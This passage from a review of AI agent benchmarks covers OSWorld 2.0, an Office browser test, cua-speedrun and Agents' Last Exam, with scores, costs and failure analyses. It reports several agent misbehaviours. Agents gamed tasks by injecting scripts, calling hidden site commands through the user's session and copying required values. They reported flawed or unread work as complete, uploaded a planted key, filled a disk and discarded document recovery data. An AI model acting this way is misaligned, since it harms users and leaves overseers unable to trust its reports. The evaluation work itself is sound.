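| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The decline is clear for the two strongest models, but each score of zero is limited evidence on its own, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% would complete none of 17 tasks about one time in six. The four zeros together are stronger evidence, though all four models attempted the same 17 tasks, so a few especially difficult or faulty ones would have affected them all.

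Length is only part of what makes a task hard. The developers called a task easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70% on it. Only 11% of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour were easy by this definition, and on 44% the models averaged below 30%. This group may contain as few as nine tasks, but the examples are convincing. For instance, an agent that works from separate screenshots may keep clicking where a moving pop-up used to be, while a person can close it without thinking.

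### Hidden and changing information

In another task, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase order using rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. Later, the manager raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice these messages and correct any entries it made under the old rules.

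The models failed this task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval. MiniMax M3 found some of the corrections but never combined them into a consistent order.

The paper concludes that agents score lowest on tasks that involve recovering unstated information, tracking many items, resolving conflicts or following changing requirements, but its own scores don't support that. Opus 4.7's partial scores on these four kinds of task ranged from 45% to 53%, around its overall average of 49%. It did worse on tasks that required precise visual work (44%) or following a tutorial (43%). GPT-5.5 was also close to its average on the four kinds, and did worst on tutorials (38%). Each model completed 3 of the 10 tasks with changing requirements, about twice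 its overall completion rate.

The developers read individual runs and recorded, for each difficulty in a task, whether the agent handled it, failed because of it or never really faced it. These records are better evidence than the score, because an agent can fail for an unrelated reason or avoid the difficulty altogether. In one task, for example, GPT-5.5 reached the required score in a browser game by injecting a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys, so it passed without showing that it could react to a moving screen.

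These labels suggest that agents often fail when they have to recover or update information, but they don't show that such tasks are harder overall than editing a video or rebuilding a machine part from a drawing. In the machine-part task, one agent worked for 202 steps and earned 35% of the credit for a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions.

Forgetting probably causes some of the failures in both groups. Yuan said that agents often pass a difficult checkpoint and then fail a simple one, because by step 300 they have lost a number they read near the start. In a short task, the number might still be on the screen.

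### Little effort spent on repair

The developers also divided the runs into five-step segments and classified what the agent was doing in each. Recovering from and repairing mistakes took up less than 7% of the effort for every model. Understanding the screen was the most common activity, at 15.5%, and checking results accounted for 9.8%.

The agents made many mistakes, so their low share of repair wasn't due to having nothing to fix. Depending on the model, 84–95% of runs ended in a state that was plausible or partly complete but wrong in some detail. In 75–83%, the agent stopped or declared the task finished when it still had important work to do or hadn't checked the result well enough.

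The step or time limit significantly restricted only one of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, which explains why raising the limit from 150 to 500 steps didn't increase its completion rate. Checking its work against the instructions before stopping would probably have helped more.

### Leaked keys and full disks

Eight kinds of safety check detect damage that the main score doesn't cover, such as exposed passwords and keys, corrupted documents, excessive use of disk space and changes to the computer's security settings. The developers apply these checks to some of the tasks and report the results separately, so an agent can get full marks for a task and still fail a safety check.

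One task ended with uploading a programming project to a code-hosting site. The developers had planted a fake access key in the project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the key in a program file, treated it as an ordinary part of the code and uploaded the file with the rest. If the key had been real, anyone who could see the project could have used the account.

In an audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space. It downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk, which could have crashed the system. During a presentation task, GPT-5.5 repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close. When the program offered to recover the open document, the agent discarded the recovery data and confirmed the choice at a second prompt. On a user's own computer, forcing LibreOffice to close could also have closed other documents with unsaved work.

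The paper gives these as examples and doesn't report an overall failure rate for the eight checks. Separately from those checks, it reports that agents extracted hidden information from an application in about 14% of the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface in 45 of its 108 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 27 of its 108.

Few users would object if an agent read a web page's code to find a price. But on a hotel booking task, GPT-5.5 had trouble with a moving pop-up, so it searched the site's code for hidden commands and used the user's logged-in session to send one directly to the booking system. It reached the right checkout page and got full marks. On a real site, such a command could skip a confirmation or warning the user would have wanted to see.

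### Scores since the launch

Completion rates have roughly doubled since June. The table combines results from Snorkel's leaderboard in early December 2026 with developers' own figures, which Steel collected in late November. The last column applies the formula for unfinished tasks.

| System | Binary completion | Partial score | Source and conditions | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
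| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Leaderboard, highest entry | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer, modified tasks and grading | 62% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Leaderboard | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Leaderboard, second entry | 54% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Developer | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Leaderboard | 49% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9% | 62.0% | Leaderboard | 48% |
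| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Developer, offline subset | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not given | 70.5% | Developer, offline subset | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | Developer, offline subset, best of three runs | – |

Simular's agent completes only 28.25% of the tasks, though its partial score of 73.0% is easy to mistake for a success rate. Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, has a lower partial score but completes 39%. Simular's agent did more of the work on the tasks it failed, but Muse Spark is the better choice for someone who wants finished work. Simular's advantage is its price of $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task, compared with $351 for Opus 4.8 at launch.

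Even the best setting for a single model can depend on the metric. In one series of Opus 5 results on the leaderboard, the partial score rises from 68.9% at "high" reasoning effort to 73.1% at "xhigh", the next level up, while binary completion falls from 36.9% to 33.3%. Steel ranks systems by partial score because that score separates weak systems better, while Epoch AI charts binary completion, so the same two systems can appear in opposite orders on the two sites.

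OpenAI reports only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, on a subset of the August release that works without internet access, and does not say how many tasks the subset contains. On the same subset, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, so Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points. OpenAI also estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time is well under the median human time of 1.6 hours for the full benchmark, but the comparison ignores the time someone would need to find and fix the agent's mistakes.

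OpenAI and Steel both note that the Claude Fable 5.1 run in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) used modified tasks and grading. Vellum lists results for two older models from Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1: Opus 5 scored 75.4% partial and 39.6% binary, and Fable 5 scored 72.9% and 36.1%. Anthropic had previously reported partial scores of 70.6% and 66.1% for the same models, so the new conditions seem to have added about five to seven points. In the same table, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by only 2.5 points in partial score and 2.1 in binary completion.

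Opus 5 has at least five published partial scores at or near its best setting, from 68.3% to 77.7%. The leaderboard lists the lowest and highest of these at the same reasoning level, with no explanation for the difference. The binary scores in these two entries, 31.43% and 44.33%, match 33 out of 105 tasks and 43 out of 97, but no whole number out of 108, so some tasks may be missing from each. If the missing tasks were harder than average, the scores are too high.

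Muse Spark 1.3 has a similar discrepancy, with 39.3% binary completion on the leaderboard and 32.0% in Meta's own report. Such differences between runs of one model are larger than most gaps between the leading models. The evidence supports a best completion rate of roughly 40%, twice the rate at launch, but it doesn't support a firm ranking of the models. Neither Snorkel nor Steel lists a result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

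## Documents, spreadsheets and presentations: working by screen or by code

The best agents complete only about 40% of OSWorld 2.0's long workflows, but they do far better on shorter office tasks. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a test in Excel, Word and PowerPoint on which three models scored 98%. The company had built the test as a benchmark, but published its findings instead because the top models had so little room left to improve.

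### Microsoft Office in a browser

The agent works in the web versions of the three programs, and its files are in a real folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. Fifteen of its 17 tools operate the browser, for example by clicking at a point, pressing keys or taking a screenshot. Another runs several browser actions in one call, and the last ends the task. The agent gets no accessibility tree, no text from inside the document and no direct access to the files. It also can't read cells from the page's code, because Office draws much of its interface as an image.

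This test isolates working by screen better than OSWorld, where an agent can open a terminal and about 15% of the tasks can be done with a terminal alone. The test also uses Microsoft's own programs. Epoch AI suspected that OSWorld's reliance on LibreOffice made little difference, and the high scores here support that, at least for the web versions of Office.

The disadvantage is that the programs run on Microsoft's servers, so a snapshot can't keep them at one version. An update could make a task easier or harder, as with OSWorld's live websites.

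Each of the 52 main tasks has a short brief and one or more files to edit. Most allow 120 turns, plus 50 if the agent has to deliver a second file, and all have a time limit of two hours. A script then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

Artificial Analysis gives the example of a spreadsheet, Supplies.xlsx, which lists figures for paper, ink and tape in May and June. The June total is missing, and the agent's task is to fill it in and save the file. The agent clicks on cell C5, types 200, presses Enter and ends the task. The grader opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and the other cells are unchanged.

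The second check would catch accidental damage that many OSWorld graders miss. The first check accepts a typed number, although a sum formula would be more useful because it would stay correct if someone later changed the price of ink. The turn limits suggest the real tasks are much longer than this one.

### Scores from screenshots alone

All four leading models ran at their highest reasoning setting. The times are estimates from the amount of text each model wrote.

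| Model | All 52 tasks | Without the two hardest | Estimated time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% | 1.5 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% | 1.9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% | 7.8 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% | 1.5 minutes |

The two hardest tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, require the agent to follow a drawn line. They account for all the points Opus lost and more than 80% of the points each of the others lost. Opus lost 2% across 52 tasks, or about one task's worth of credit, so it must have earned only about half the credit on these two. The order of the top four models depends on these tasks, so that order is weak evidence about office work in general.

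The scores include partial credit, but Opus got full marks on 50 of the 52 tasks (96%). The scores don't show how many tasks earned Terra full marks, because the 0.4% it lost on the other 50 tasks could be a fifth of the credit on one task or a small mistake in each of ten.

### Misread values

Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. In 2024, inaccurate clicks were a very common problem.

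Most of the remaining failures come from misreading. Artificial Analysis examined where seven models lost points and attributed between 48% and 100% of each model's losses to reading errors. An agent that reads 130 as 180 will enter the wrong total even if it clicks on the right cell, makes no other mistake and saves the file.

Many of these errors recur. When Terra, Haiku, GPT-6 Luna and MiMo-V2.6-Pro repeated the tasks, 29% to 54% of their lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt. Chance alone would produce a much smaller share. If every item had the same independent probability q of going wrong on each attempt, this share would be q^(k−1) for k attempts. With q at 10%, that is 10% for two attempts and 1% for three.

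A likely reason is that the file looks the same each time, so a model that can't make out a detail once will probably miss it again. The article associates consistent failure with weaker models, but Terra, one of the three top scorers, is among the four.

Not all models are consistent on office tasks. On AA-AnalystAgent, another test by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 81% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 41% on all five.

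Artificial Analysis's conclusion that retries don't help much is a little too strong, because 46% to 71% of the lost points were on items that the model got right at least once. But the user doesn't know which attempt is right. Comparing two finished spreadsheets would reveal errors where the attempts disagree, but not values that the agent misread the same way both times.

### Flawed work reported as finished

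Agents rarely warn the user about these errors. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations.

The 400 attempts include only flawed work, so the 87% figure is not the share of all such reports that are false. How far a user can trust a report depends mostly on how often the model makes mistakes. Opus lost points on only two of the 52 tasks, so at least 96% of its work was correct, whatever it reported. A weaker model's reports would be wrong much more often, even if it were equally confident.

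False reports caused by misreading are also unusual because the agent may have no sign that anything went wrong. Looking at the same screenshot again might not help. A better check would compare the result with other information, for example by testing whether the new total is consistent with the rows above it.

Agents also overstate their work when they have direct access to the evidence. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on reviewing collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such claims as in runs where they opened every file. Working through code therefore doesn't eliminate false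 reports, though it may remove some of the reading errors behind them.

### The same office tasks with code

Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the agents the same briefs and files but only three tools: one to run code, one to view an image and one to finish. The top models scored two to three points higher than in the browser, where they had lost about that many points, so their scores with code must be close to 100%.

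Using code reduced costs much more than it improved accuracy. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and one by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. Astra and Sol also cost about half as much with code. A program can read a whole worksheet as text at once, while an agent that works by screen has to scroll and take screenshots, each of which adds to the cost because the model has to process it.

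The company also built 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files each and limits of 350 to 900 turns. Using code cut their cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for Luna. The choice of model affects cost even more than the choice of tools. In the browser, Opus cost 17 times as much as Terra, though both reached 98%.

Agents sometimes do better working by screen than by code. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) tested the model Kimi K2.6 on OSWorld's office tasks in three versions of the framework CoAct-1. The model scored 55.6% with code alone, 68.9% with the screen alone and 77.6% with both.

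The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. In the Microsoft Office test, everything that matters is in a file the agent already has. OSWorld's office tasks can also depend on the state of an open program, such as its zoom level or which panels are visible. The studies also used different models, and Kimi K2.6 may be worse than the newest models at writing code for office files.

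An agent that can use both the screen and code can use each where it works best. In one run described in *OS-Helix*, the agent has to address an e-mail to students who haven't paid their tuition fees. It uses code to filter the payment spreadsheet, then returns to the mail program and fills in the recipients on the screen. In another, it finds the pattern of a course's web addresses by looking at the browser, then runs a loop to download the remaining lecture files.

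So the lower cost and nearly perfect scores apply only to agents that are allowed to run code and can access the files. A company whose records can be reached only through an old program, like those in *LegacyWorld*, has to rely on the results for agents that work by screen. The same goes for work in which the steps themselves matter. Some of the briefs named an action in the interface, such as Cut (Ctrl+X), and Artificial Analysis left them unchanged for the runs with code. An agent in those runs could get full marks without using the command, because the grader examines only the saved file.

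### How much of office work is solved

The company tried to make its tasks harder by tightening them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and expanding the parts that had caused failures. None of these changes produced fair tasks that separated the top models by their skill in using a browser.

If these models rarely make mistakes with the browser, a task writer has to add something else to make them fail, such as a detail that is hard to see or an ambiguous instruction. Making a task harder until one particular model fails also biases it against that model, because the writer is partly selecting for that model's bad luck.

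The word "solved" is therefore reasonable for operating Office in a browser when the brief is clear and a script can check the result, but not for office work as a whole. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) had introduced 200 tasks in which agents produce slide decks, spreadsheets and reports from files such as architectural drawings and clinical scans. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53% and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 57%, although both could run code and view images.

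Those figures cover only the harder criteria, which the benchmark's designers chose to separate strong models, so the difference between 53% and 98% exaggerates the gap. But the result fits the errors in the Office test. Agents can operate the programs but have more trouble understanding complicated visual material.

Finding the relevant information is another difficulty. The 25 banking tasks take their scenario from AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks with thousands of source files, including chat messages, e-mails and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 was the best model when the benchmark launched in June 2026, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. Newer models may do better, but a 3% success rate is very far from solving the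 benchmark.

Precise formatting was also a weakness in June. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave coding agents a standardised exam in office skills. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 53.0% with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with a community reference score of 95.5%. Even when its code ran correctly, it lost marks on details such as exact style names, colour values and chart layout. Opus 5.5 would probably score higher, so the result is better evidence of what an office test can demand than of how well today's best agents perform.

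The 52 tasks also start from supplied files, but much office work starts from a blank page. *PPT-Eval*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, covers creating content as well as editing it. A script can verify that a total is 200 but can't easily assess whether a new slide makes its point.

### Timing agents with cua-speedrun

When several agents score almost the same, their speed and cost may matter more than their scores. *cua-speedrun*, which Aggarwal and colleagues released in September 2026, measures all three on standardised virtual machines.

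The researchers first removed OSWorld tasks that depend on live public services. Three reviewers had to agree on every task that stayed, which left 295. They then chose 50 that would represent the rest. For each task i, they made a list of the partial scores and full passes that nine agents had achieved on it, and they measured the distance D_ij between the lists for every pair of tasks. The chosen set S of K tasks, from a total of N, is the one with the lowest value they could find for

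(2/KN) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_j D_ij − (1/K²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} D_ij.

In the first term, j runs over all N tasks, so the term is small if the chosen tasks resemble the whole benchmark. The second term favours variety among them. (The full formula also includes a constant and a scaling factor, which don't affect the choice.)

The 50 tasks take about 15% as long to run as all 295. To test the method, the researchers left out one agent at a time, chose the tasks without using its results, and then estimated its full score from those tasks. The average error was 2.2 percentage points. With 49 or 51 tasks it was more than four points, so the accuracy with 50 seems partly due to luck. For OSWorld 2.0, they chose 52 tasks from a pool of 63.

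Timing starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when the agent finishes or reaches a limit, so it excludes starting the machine, preparing the task and grading. If the infrastructure fails, the run is repeated, but if the agent fails, its time and cost stay in the average. An agent can therefore look fast because it gives up early, or slow because it keeps repeating a useless action.

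The table shows average scores, including partial credit, with the average time and model cost per task.

| Agent and reasoning effort | OSWorld score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0 score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | 68.2% | 15 min | $6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 76.9% | 21 min | $8.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 23 min | $1.88 |
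| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 34 min | $2.91 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 52.1% | 23 min | $10.01 |
| Kimi K3, max | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 28.5% | 80 min | $5.63 |

On OSWorld, these scores span only four points, or two tasks out of 50, which is too little to rank the agents. But Kimi took five times as long as Opus, and Gemini at low effort cost less than a sixth as much as Astra at xhigh. The fastest agents are now about as quick as people, whose median time on the original OSWorld tasks was 112 seconds.

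Gemini at low effort, the cheap option, matched the best score on OSWorld but got less than half of Astra's best score on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0. Costs on OSWorld 2.0 are still far below the $72 per attempt that Claude Opus 4.8 cost at the benchmark's launch, though Opus 5 ran only at low effort.

### Why more thinking can save time

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, took 492 seconds per OSWorld task and scored 33.6% at low reasoning effort, compared with 268 seconds and 57.6% at medium. At low effort it wrote less but kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations.

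Because the averages include failures, they can't show whether extra reasoning slows an agent down on tasks it can already do. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore separately compared effort levels on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that a model completed at every level. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 48% longer at medium effort than at low effort across all 52 tasks, but only 6% longer on the five it always completed. Most of the extra time apparently went into tasks that it had failed, or only partly done, at low effort. Five tasks is a very small sample, but going from medium to high effort more than doubled the time on them, with no possible gain in score.

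Sending several actions at once saves time more dependably, at least for Astra. At xhigh effort, Astra took 183 seconds per task when it had to look at the screen after every action and 127 seconds when it didn't, with the same score. In one task, cleaning up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet, its slowest run entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds. Its fastest run selected the whole range, filled it with one formula and saved, taking 40 seconds.

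A faster computer can slow an agent down. When the researchers cut the environment's processing time from about 13 seconds per task to a third of a second, Astra's total time rose from 90 seconds to 99 because screenshots arrived before the program had reacted. In one run, Astra opened the Save As window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and took nearly six seconds to request another.

These measurements also suggest that the times in the Office test are too low. Artificial Analysis calculates them by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its writing speed, which leaves out the time spent processing screenshots and waiting for the browser. At low effort, Astra wrote 1,579 tokens per OSWorld task, which would take 16 seconds at 100 tokens per second, but the measured total was 90 seconds.

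All the cua-speedrun agents worked through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so the study doesn't show how much time code tools would save. It does show that the harness can garble an agent's input, a risk mainly for agents that work by screen, which depend on it to type and click. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 94 kinds of input through pyautogui, the library that OSWorld's agents use, and 11 went wrong. Accented letters disappeared, and "<" arrived as ">", which would reverse a comparison in a spreadsheet formula.

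## Agents' Last Exam: coding, data analysis and other professional work

Word, Excel and PowerPoint are a small part of the software professionals use. *Spider2-V* (2024), an early benchmark for more specialised work, is now mainly of historical interest. It adapted OSWorld's environment to data science and data engineering, with tasks covering the stages of a data pipeline. Some tasks come from official tutorials for tools such as Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, and Superset, which makes charts and dashboards. Agents could also consult a library of documents.

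*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from projects that professionals had already finished. Tutorials are a more convenient source of tasks, but they show simplified work and their solutions are public. The benchmark was released in June 2026 and covers fields from coding and data analysis to engineering, medicine, law and film.

### From a finished project to a test

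To decide which kinds of work to include, the team started from O*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations. They used a language model to pick out those with valuable work that people can do entirely at a computer. They grouped these into 51 subfields, then added four newer ones that the official classification lacks.

More than 250 experts contributed to the benchmark by submitting past projects that had taken them days or weeks, along with the input files, the software, the expected result and a way to check it. Reviewers treat a submission much like a conference paper and often send it back for revision. Engineers then turn it into a working test, and a committee of experts checks that the reference result is correct and the tolerances are reasonable.

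The collection has 1,490 tasks from 960 workflows, because one workflow can have several versions. A machining workflow, for example, has 18 different workpieces and a single grader. Only about 150 tasks are public. When the team ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the whole collection, its pass rate was higher than on the public tasks, which include all the hardest ones. Public scores therefore probably understate how well agents would do on the full collection.

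### The machine and the hidden answer

Each workflow has a program with three functions. The load function describes the task and specifies the operating system and hardware it needs. The start function prepares a Windows or Linux virtual machine by copying in the input files and opening the software. After the run, the evaluate function calculates a score between 0 and 1.

The agent can use the command line, the web and 14 tools for operating the desktop, and has up to five hours. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks, and agents often use scripts even for those. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of skill at operating graphical software than a high score on OSWorld 2.0.

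Agents' Last Exam keeps the correct result in a folder that the agent can't open during the run, whereas OSWorld's reference files are public. Luo and colleagues' audit of passing runs showed that hiding the answer doesn't prevent every shortcut.

Scripts grade 93% of the workflows. Depending on the task, a script might look for one exact answer, compare each number in a table with the reference, or run the agent's program on test cases. Many graders also set conditions that the agent must meet before it can earn any credit. In the machining workflow, a collision between the cutting tool and the part means a score of zero. If there is no collision, the grader compares 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part with the reference shape and calculates

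score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm).

A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and the rest within 2 mm would score 0.86.

Model judges grade the other 7%, mostly images, video and 3D scenes. They answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a texture has obvious seams, and a script combines the answers into a score.

### Preparing a set of X-rays

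In one data task, the agent receives nine chest X-rays. Two readers have each drawn boxes where they think part of the lung has collapsed, and the agent has to decide which reader was right about each image. The input files include these boxes, clinical notes and rules for formatting the results. The agent should inspect the images in MicroDicom, a viewer for medical scans, and deliver three tables containing the chosen boxes, a log of its decisions and its final impressions.

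The grader first checks for missing files, wrong column headings and invalid labels. The log and the impressions must match the hidden references exactly. For the boxes, the agent must choose the reader whom the reference supports, and the box must have an intersection over union of at least 0.50 with the correct box. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size reach 0.50 when they share two thirds of each box's area.

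Claude Opus 4.7 delivered all three tables for all nine X-rays but scored only 0.333. The record of the run shows that the agent reviewed only a few images in detail. For the rest, it relied on the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb.

A task counts as a full pass only if the agent earns full credit. Sun and colleagues label runs that scored 0.429 and 0.476 "partial", and runs that scored 0 failures. A partial score doesn't guarantee that part of the work was sound. In the run that scored 0.476, the agent had to simulate the filling of an injection mould, but it estimated some of the results instead of taking them from the finished simulation. An agent can also do useful work and still score 0. On a music task, an agent exported a MIDI file but scored 0 because the grader also requires a printed musical score and a screenshot.

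### Three levels of difficulty

The table shows the paper's results for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had the highest overall pass rate at 24.0%. The last column gives the highest pass rate of any system on each tier.

| Tier | Tasks | Full passes, GPT-5.5 | Mean score, GPT-5.5 | Most full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 23.6% |
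| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.6% |

Some tasks belong to more than one tier, so there are 152 different tasks. On the hardest tier, a score of 2.6% corresponds to a single task. Scores there are low partly by design, since the tier consists of workflows that most agents fail. Full-Spectrum is probably the best guide to professional work in general, because it has at least one task from each of the 55 subfields.

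GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but passed only 23.3% of the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that an agent can attempt without a desktop.

The team also used language models to find out why Claude Opus 4.7 failed. The most common causes were a wrong strategy (30%), a lack of specialist knowledge (25%) and stopping before the work was complete (17%). Only 4% came from trouble with the graphical interface. Sun and colleagues conclude that a lack of specialist knowledge is the main obstacle, although a wrong strategy caused more of the failures.

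Agents' Last Exam also finds that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. When 12 models used the same harness, their pass rates differed by up to 16.8 percentage points, while switching harnesses changed the pass rates of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 by 5 to 7 points. GPT-5.4 didn't fit this pattern. It passed 20.5% of the tasks in the OpenClaw harness but only 7.2% in Codex, a gap almost as large as the one between the best and worst models.

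### Scores from June to November 2026

Snorkel AI's explainer, *Agents' Last Exam*, puts GPT-5.5 at roughly 26%, slightly above the paper's figure, but the model did not lead for long. By mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 30.6%, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the benchmark's makers. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for version 1, *Agents' Last Exam*, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 38.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the newer version in late November with 45.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

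| Version | Date | Model | Full passes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| 1 | Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | 56.5% |
| 1 | Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| 1 | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% |
| 1.1 | November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| 1.1 | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| 1.1 | November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
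| 1.1 | November 2026 | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| 1.1 | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Version 1.1 has only 122 public tasks, and the change affected models differently. Astra's pass rate rose by 8.4 points and Opus 5.5's by 5.2, while GPT-5.6 Sol's hardly changed and its mean score fell by 5.2 points. Different reasoning settings may explain part of the variation.

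Astra's two pass rates correspond to 52 tasks out of 152 and 52 out of 122, so its apparent improvement could come entirely from the removal of tasks it had failed. The archived page lists 147 tasks, but its percentages match whole numbers out of 152.

On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon passed only four more tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra. With 122 tasks, a score near 46% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the order of the leading models could easily be due to chance. The November leaderboard does not include Astra.

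Some published figures are mean scores rather than pass rates. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, with no further label. That figure matches the model's mean score on version 1, where it finished only 34.2% of the tasks.

The archived leaderboard also lists estimated costs of $1,340 for a full run with Opus 5.5 and $318 for one with GPT-6 Sol, or about $23 and $6.50 per finished task. Opus 5.5 finished nine more tasks than GPT-6 Sol.

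### How many passes hold up

All these scores depend on recorded passes. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested whether such passes hold up. They ran five agents once on each of 108 public tasks. A recorded pass had to meet four conditions:

- The task's own grader awards a pass again when it runs on the saved files.
- The values that earned credit come from the agent's computations or from material it read. Copying a value doesn't count if the task required the agent to calculate it.
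- The agent didn't make a serious false claim about its work.
- Five new runs all end in the same category: pass, partial or fail.

The researchers ran this last test on 50 tasks, for which the agents had 84 recorded passes. Only 19 of these passes (22.6%) met all four conditions, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.0% to 32.6%. A pass can fail several checks, so it can be counted in more than one column.

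| Model | Recorded passes | Failed re-grading | Failed check on values | Serious false claim | Changed category | Met all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

One of the 19 was a program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to price American put options, which let their holder sell an asset at an agreed price K at any time before a deadline. The program simulates many possible price paths and works backwards from the deadline. If the asset's current price is S, selling now earns a profit of K − S. At each date, the program compares this profit with an estimate of what the option is worth if the holder waits. The holder should sell if K − S is larger.

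In the task's three stages, the agent checks its simulation against the Black-Scholes formula, a standard way to price simpler options, then prices an option on one asset, then one on a basket of five. Sonnet scored 1.0, and the grader confirmed the score on the saved files. The researchers traced all 60 credited values to the agent's computations or inputs, and five new runs also scored 1.0.

GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 1.0 on a task about annotating genetic variants, but it had copied a value from the instructions instead of calculating it, as required. Of five new runs, three scored 1.0 and two scored 0.

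#### What the 22.6% leaves out

Some of the other 65 passes may have been deserved, because they didn't meet the conditions only for lack of evidence. Of the 34 that failed re-grading, ten came from tasks whose graders can't run outside the original machine, and one couldn't be verified for another reason. Excluding the ten, 19 of 74 passes (25.7%) met all four conditions.

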